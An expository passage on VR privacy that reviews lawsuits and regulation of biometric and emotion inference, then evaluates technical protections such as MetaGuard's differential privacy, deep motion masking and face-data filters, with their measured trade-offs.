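The "actual knowledge" test gives developers a reason not to estimate their players' ages. A developer that estimates age from headset height might discover that many of its players are under 13, and would then find it harder to claim ignorance than one that never looked at the data. It isn't settled whether an uncertain guess counts as actual knowledge, but a lawyer might well advise the developer not to build the model.

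### Lawsuits and enforcement

Jarin and colleagues write that privacy concerns about immersive systems have already led to lawsuits and enforcement over biometric data. But the best-known biometric cases concern photographs or phone cameras, and no prominent ruling has decided whether headset motion or facial weights are biometric data.

The closest parallel is a lawsuit that Illinois users brought against Snap under BIPA over Snapchat's Lenses, which put dog ears and other effects on a user's face. Snap agreed in 2022 to settle for $35 million. It denied breaking the law and said that Lenses could locate a face but not identify whose it was. A headset maker could make the same argument about face tracking that animates an avatar's smile. Because Snap settled, we don't know whether its argument would have won in court. Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas in 2024 is a weaker parallel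 because it was about recognising faces in photographs.

Regulators have dealt more directly with VR in cases about children. In May 2023 the FTC proposed to stop Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, expressly including data from its VR products. The FTC alleged that Meta had breached an earlier privacy order, and Meta contested the proposal. In 2025 Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate whether Meta was collecting data from under-13s in its social world Horizon Worlds without parental consent. Neither the proposal nor the complaint is a finding that Meta broke the law, and neither was mainly about inferring traits from movement.

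Europe's emotion ban is also largely untested. About a year after the Commission issued its guidelines in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported no announced enforcement of the Act's bans. That may mean companies are complying, but violations would also be hard to detect.

### Regulating the data or its use

BIPA mostly regulates types of data, and its duties begin when a company collects a listed measurement. The AI Act's workplace ban mostly regulates a use, although it also requires the data to be biometric. The ban would cover an employer that inferred anger from how hard an employee was typing, but not one that inferred it from the wording of an email.

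Rules about data types are easier to enforce than rules about how data is used, because an outsider can check whether an app requests facial data but usually can't check what a developer's server does with it. They also apply before anyone has built a model to make inferences from the data.

Laws that list the data they cover go out of date and can miss obvious cases. Illinois lawmakers had fingerprints and face scans in mind when they wrote BIPA, so they excluded height, which was a harmless physical description until every VR headset started measuring it. Adding headset position to the list would fix this, but then every VR app would need written permission for data it can't work without, and people would get used to signing without reading.

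Daniel Solove, a law professor, objects more generally in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that if companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, nearly all data becomes sensitive and the special category no longer separates it from other data. He thinks the law should focus on use, harm and risk. A broad reading of the EU court's reasoning in C-184/20 could lead to the result he describes, because it would put the motion data of every multiplayer game under Article 9.

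A rule about use can distinguish between a horror game that skips its worst scenes for anxious players and an employer that refuses to promote anxious workers. It also covers new sensors automatically. But it depends on a company's intent, which the company can describe flatteringly, for example by renaming a stress score "readiness" or "engagement". The Commission partly anticipated this, and its guidelines warn that calling an emotion an attitude doesn't avoid the ban.

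In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed that companies should have to justify a high-risk inference before drawing it. A company would have to explain why the data was an acceptable basis for the inference, why the conclusion was relevant to the decision, and whether the method was statistically reliable. For example, a company that wanted to label workers "organised" from their hand movements would have to show that its model did better than labelling everyone organised. Many published VR models would have difficulty passing that test, but a sufficiently accurate model could meet the reliability requirement even if it inferred something that nobody ought to infer.

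Whether the law should restrict the collection of data or its use depends on the sensor. Few apps need facial data, and requests for it are visible, so a strict rule on collecting it would have little effect on most developers. But every app needs the headset's position, so only a rule on use can stop a company from estimating a player's height and using it to guess their sex.

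## Limiting inference by withholding or altering the data

A legal limit on profiling works only if companies obey it. Technical protections aim to stop a company from inferring a wearer's traits even if it tries, either by withholding data from the app or by altering the data before the app receives it. All of them interfere with the app to some extent, because the movements that reveal those traits also control the game and animate the avatar.

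### Sending less

The simplest protection is to switch off a group of sensors, but the app then loses any feature that depends on them. This works for face and finger tracking but not for head tracking, which every VR app needs.

A headset could instead process the data itself and send the app only events, such as "the player pressed button three", as the Vision Pro already does with eye gaze. A quiz or a menu needs nothing more, and the app would never receive the headset's height. However, events can't animate an avatar, and Ibragimov and Ragan point out that it would be hard to verify a leaderboard score from part of a recording. Events can also reveal personal information. The escape room measured reaction time from button presses, and its colour-blindness puzzle would still work if the app received only the answer.

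### Adding noise to a reported height

A headset could also report a false height. Differential privacy is a mathematical way to state how much a random change hides. In the central version, a trusted server collects true values and adds noise to the totals it publishes. In the local version, each person's device adds noise before it sends anything, so nobody has to trust the server. A random procedure M is ε-locally differentially private if, for any two true values x and x′ and any set of outputs S:

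Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

If ε is 1, one wearer's headset can be at most about 2.7 (e^1) times as likely as any other wearer's to report a given height, such as 150 centimetres. A smaller ε hides more, and at 0 the report would contain no information about the wearer.

*Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (Nair, Munilla-Garrido and Song, 2022) applies this idea in MetaGuard, an "incognito mode" for VR. MetaGuard draws a false height from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at the true height and falls away exponentially on both sides. If the result is outside a plausible range, MetaGuard draws again. Setting the noise scale to the width of that range divided by ε satisfies the formula.

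*Exploring the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (2024), by Samantha Aziz and Oleg Komogortsev, applied MetaGuard's method with headset heights limited to 132–182 centimetres and ε set to 1. The noise scale is therefore 50 centimetres, the full width of that range.

In the earlier example, a simple cut-off on height identified sex correctly for 82% of adults. The matching headset heights would average about 166 centimetres for men and 153 for women. This is roughly what the noise would do to the guess, and to the reported headset height of a man of average height:

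| ε | Noise scale | Average change in his headset height | Sex guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0 cm | 82% |
| 10 | 5 cm | 4.6 cm | 75% |
| 5 | 10 cm | 7.5 cm | 68% |
| 1 | 50 cm | 12.4 cm | 55% |

At ε = 1, the observer's guess is little better than a coin toss, but the man's avatar could be anything from 34 centimetres too short to 16 centimetres too tall. At ε = 10, the avatar is usually close to his real height, but the observer keeps most of the advantage over random guessing.

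If the software randomly picks a height of 150 centimetres for a wearer who is 166 centimetres tall, and lowers only the headset, a hand held at chin height will appear just above the avatar's eyes. The software therefore has to move the hands too, and the wearer may then misjudge the reach to a virtual shelf. Nair and colleagues expect wearers to adapt, because people in earlier experiments learned to control virtual bodies unlike their own.

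MetaGuard keeps the same offset throughout a session. Fresh noise in every reading would make the avatar shake, and an observer with 90 readings a second could soon average most of it away. Each new random offset also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. If a company can link sessions by account name, 25 sessions at ε = 1 give a total ε of 25. Using the same false height in every session would stop the total from growing, but that height could then help an observer recognise the wearer.

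For yes-or-no facts, MetaGuard uses randomised response. In the basic form of this method, the software flips a coin and reports the truth on heads. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. The report is true 75% of the time, three times as often as it is false, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

The guarantee covers only the measurements that receive noise, and MetaGuard leaves rotations unchanged. MetaGuard's designers repeated three earlier attack studies, including the escape room study, and reported that the attacks became much less successful. It is one of the few protections that researchers have tested on attributes as well as identity. But in later work, Nair and colleagues trained a stronger identification model on MetaGuard's output. Among 1,000 Beat Saber players, the model was 96.3% accurate, compared with 96.5% on unprotected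 data, because it had learned to ignore the altered measurements. A model could presumably also still infer any attributes that wrist rotations reveal.

Simpler distortions do even less to hide height. Ibragimov and Ragan compared three: adding random jitter to each frame, averaging each position with the ones just before it, and freezing the position for several frames at a time. None would change a standing player's average headset height by much.

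Their study measured whether people would accept the distortions, not how well the distortions protect privacy. The 286 participants watched recordings of someone else playing Beat Saber, in which the movements were off by 1 to 11 centimetres on average. The size of the error explained less than 1% of the variation in each viewer's acceptance, so it is a poor guide to whether people will use a protection. Viewers' own ratings of precision, timing, privacy risk and trust explained 37.5%, though some of that may be because people who liked a clip rated everything about it highly.

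### Replacing the way someone moves

Deep motion masking, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes all 21 position and rotation values together. The researchers trained one network to recognise whether two recordings came from the same Beat Saber level, whoever was playing, and another to recognise whether they came from the same player, whatever the level. They then trained a third network to alter recordings so that the level still matched the original but the player didn't. A fourth network removes leftover jitter. At the start of each session, the software draws 32 random numbers that determine the false movement style used throughout.

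Masking reduced the accuracy of three models at identifying players among 1,000 from at least 90% to between 0.1% and 3.7%, even when the models had trained on masked recordings. The 0.1% result came from a model with the same basic design as the networks that had helped to train the mask. The researchers think the mask had become particularly effective at preventing identification by that design, so other models are a fairer test.

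The masking takes less than a millisecond. In a simulation of Beat Saber, it moved the average cut by about 6.5 centimetres relative to the centre of the block and changed scores by 0.7%. Nair and colleagues asked 182 people, mostly expert players, to pick out the altered recording, if there was one, from sets of four. People picked masked recordings only slightly more often than unaltered ones, which they wrongly picked 18% of the time. A computer, however, could tell masked from unmasked movement almost perfectly. The researchers warn that the errors may be too large for telemedicine or competitive gaming. They trained the system only on Beat Saber.

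Nair and colleagues also argue that hiding identity must, in practice, hide any attributes correlated with it, but they tested only identification. Their argument has a gap, because picking one person out of 1,000 takes much more information than guessing a yes-or-no fact. Suppose the masked recordings perfectly revealed each player's sex, age group and height group, and that each of these split the players evenly and independently. An observer could narrow the 1,000 players down to 125 and would then guess the right one 0.8% of the time. That is well within the range of the published results, so identification accuracy can be very low even when an observer can infer all three attributes perfectly. Nair and colleagues add that nobody could link such attributes to a known person, but a game can choose an advert for an anxious player without knowing who the player is.

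Changing a person's apparent body size doesn't necessarily change their style of movement. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024) gives the example of a woman crossing her hands in front of her. An existing method transferred her movement to a man's larger skeleton, but the result looked like a man imitating her. The paper's own method also changed her style, while keeping the action recognisable.

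*Pantomime* (Hanisch, Todt and Strufe, 2026) uses models that other researchers had trained on large collections of human movement. These models compress a pose, or the change from one pose to the next, into a short list of numbers, and can turn such a list back into a plausible movement. Pantomime adds noise to the list rather than to the joints. Noise on the joints can produce impossible bodies, and an observer can use the constraints of human anatomy to remove some of that noise.

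Pantomime reduced identification accuracy to 10% against an observer who knew about the protection. People also judged how natural the altered movement looked and how similar the action was to the original. The paper cites evidence that a person's walk can reveal Parkinson's disease, but it measures privacy only by identification, so its results don't show whether Pantomime would hide the disease.

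*MIRAGE* (2026), a newer system for full-body movement, alters each frame as it arrives, based on earlier frames. Its main test also uses an observer trained on altered data and also covers only identity. Software retrained on the altered movement recognised 83.9% of actions, compared with 89.1% for the original movement. Software trained only on unaltered movement recognised 37% of actions in the altered movement. An existing app might therefore misread a player's gestures until its developer retrained it.

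### Protecting the face

Local differential privacy is harder to apply to a face than to height because a face has so many measurements. Suppose a headset divides an ε of 1 equally among 64 facial weights. Each weight gets an ε of 1/64, so the noise scale is 64 for a value that runs from 0 to 1, and the noise would hide a smile almost completely.

*Privatar* (2026) tries to reduce this problem for avatars that a headset needs another computer's help to draw. It keeps the most identifying components of the facial data on the headset, sends the rest to the other computer, and fits the noise to each person's usual expressions. It needs up to 17.6 times less noise than the standard approach for the same level of guarantee. The researchers tested it against neural networks designed to identify expressions, which is closer to inferring emotion than most tests in this field. However, the method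 is meant to hide expressions from the other computer, not from people in the virtual room, who still see the avatar smile or frown.

*p-Blend* (2025), by Jingwei Liu and others, alters the blendshape weights to prevent re-identification. According to Ibragimov and colleagues, it was tested on 45 people and eight models. Preventing re-identification in that test wouldn't show that the altered weights also hide age or emotion. If an avatar still has to smile when its owner does, the weights must keep much of the information an emotion model needs.

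*Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality* (2025) alters a realistic avatar to make the wearer harder to identify, while deliberately preserving attributes that are part of the wearer's sense of self. Many people would want those attributes kept, but keeping them is the opposite of protecting them from inference.

Meta-Guardian, by Sood and colleagues, is a filter that developers add to Quest Pro apps. Every ten seconds, a small neural network uses 14 face and gaze values to classify the wearer's state, for example as neutral, engaged or stressed. The settings and the wearer's consent determine whether the filter then blocks data it classes as sensitive.

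Sood and colleagues found that apps worked equally well with the filter on and off, but didn't test whether anyone could identify people or infer their attributes from the filtered data. Their graphs of facial movement look similar before and after filtering, and they report that emotional cues remained detectable with the filter on. They present this as evidence that the filter doesn't spoil the experience, but a filter that removed nothing important would produce the same result. The developer also controls some of the settings, so the filter might restrain an outside company's code within the app but not a developer who wants the data.

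### Protections tested on observers who don't know about them

In their September 2026 review, Ibragimov and colleagues counted 50 papers on protecting motion data. Forty-two address identification, compared with six for demographics, six for health and physiology, and one for cognitive and affective states such as stress. Only two of the 50, *p-Blend* and the realistic avatars, protect facial motion.

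The results also depend on what the observer knows. If software lowered every headset's reported height by 10 centimetres, an observer would misjudge every player's height unless they knew about the change and added the 10 centimetres back. Of the 50 papers, 26 tested protections only against observers who didn't know about them, 11 only against observers who did, and five against both. A company that wanted to profile players would have good reason to find out how the protection worked, so the 26 papers probably overstate how well their protections work.

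Thirty of the protections are meant for live use, when a delay or a misplaced hand could spoil the game or make the wearer feel sick. Only ten of the 30 papers on these protections include a user study. The tests have a median of 61 people but vary greatly in size, which makes them hard to compare. For example, an identification rate of 10% is much more worrying among 50,000 people than among 20.

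### Signals that stay exposed

If one signal is protected, an observer can often use another. *Toward Practical Privacy in XR* (2025) tested four ways of altering eye data and ten ways of altering body motion, with up to 407 people. Altering eye data alone gave moderate protection against identification, and altering body motion worked much better. Well-chosen pairs of methods reduced identification from 80.3% to 26.3% in casual apps such as Job Simulator, and from 84.8% to 26.1% in competitive games such as Beat Saber.

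An app can sometimes infer a hidden attribute from a related one. Arm span is usually close to height, and Aziz and Komogortsev assumed the two were equal when they set up MetaGuard. An app that received a false height and a true arm span could use the arm span to correct the height, so MetaGuard adds noise to both. Even then, hiding height does little to conceal a player's sex from an app that also has access to the player's voice.

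None of the software protections works against the headset's maker, because noise, masks and filters all act after the maker's software has read the sensors. Nair and colleagues explain that a version of MetaGuard inside an app can protect the wearer from game servers and other users, but not from the app itself. Building it into the headset's software would also protect the wearer from the app, but the maker would have to agree and would still have access to the original data.

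A leaderboard that checks scores also needs players' original movement data. Ibragimov and Ragan warn that players who altered their data before submitting it might give themselves a longer reach. The leaderboard can publish an altered copy, but players have to trust it with the original.

The wearer can hide something from the headset's maker only by changing the movement before the sensors record it or by blocking the sensors. Only three of the 50 papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed take this approach. The review's examples include footwear that changes the wearer's walk, obscuring the eye-tracking sensors and deliberately behaving differently. These methods can be tiring or uncomfortable and can make tracking worse. Covering the face cameras only disables the avatar's expressions, but covering the cameras that track the room would stop the game.
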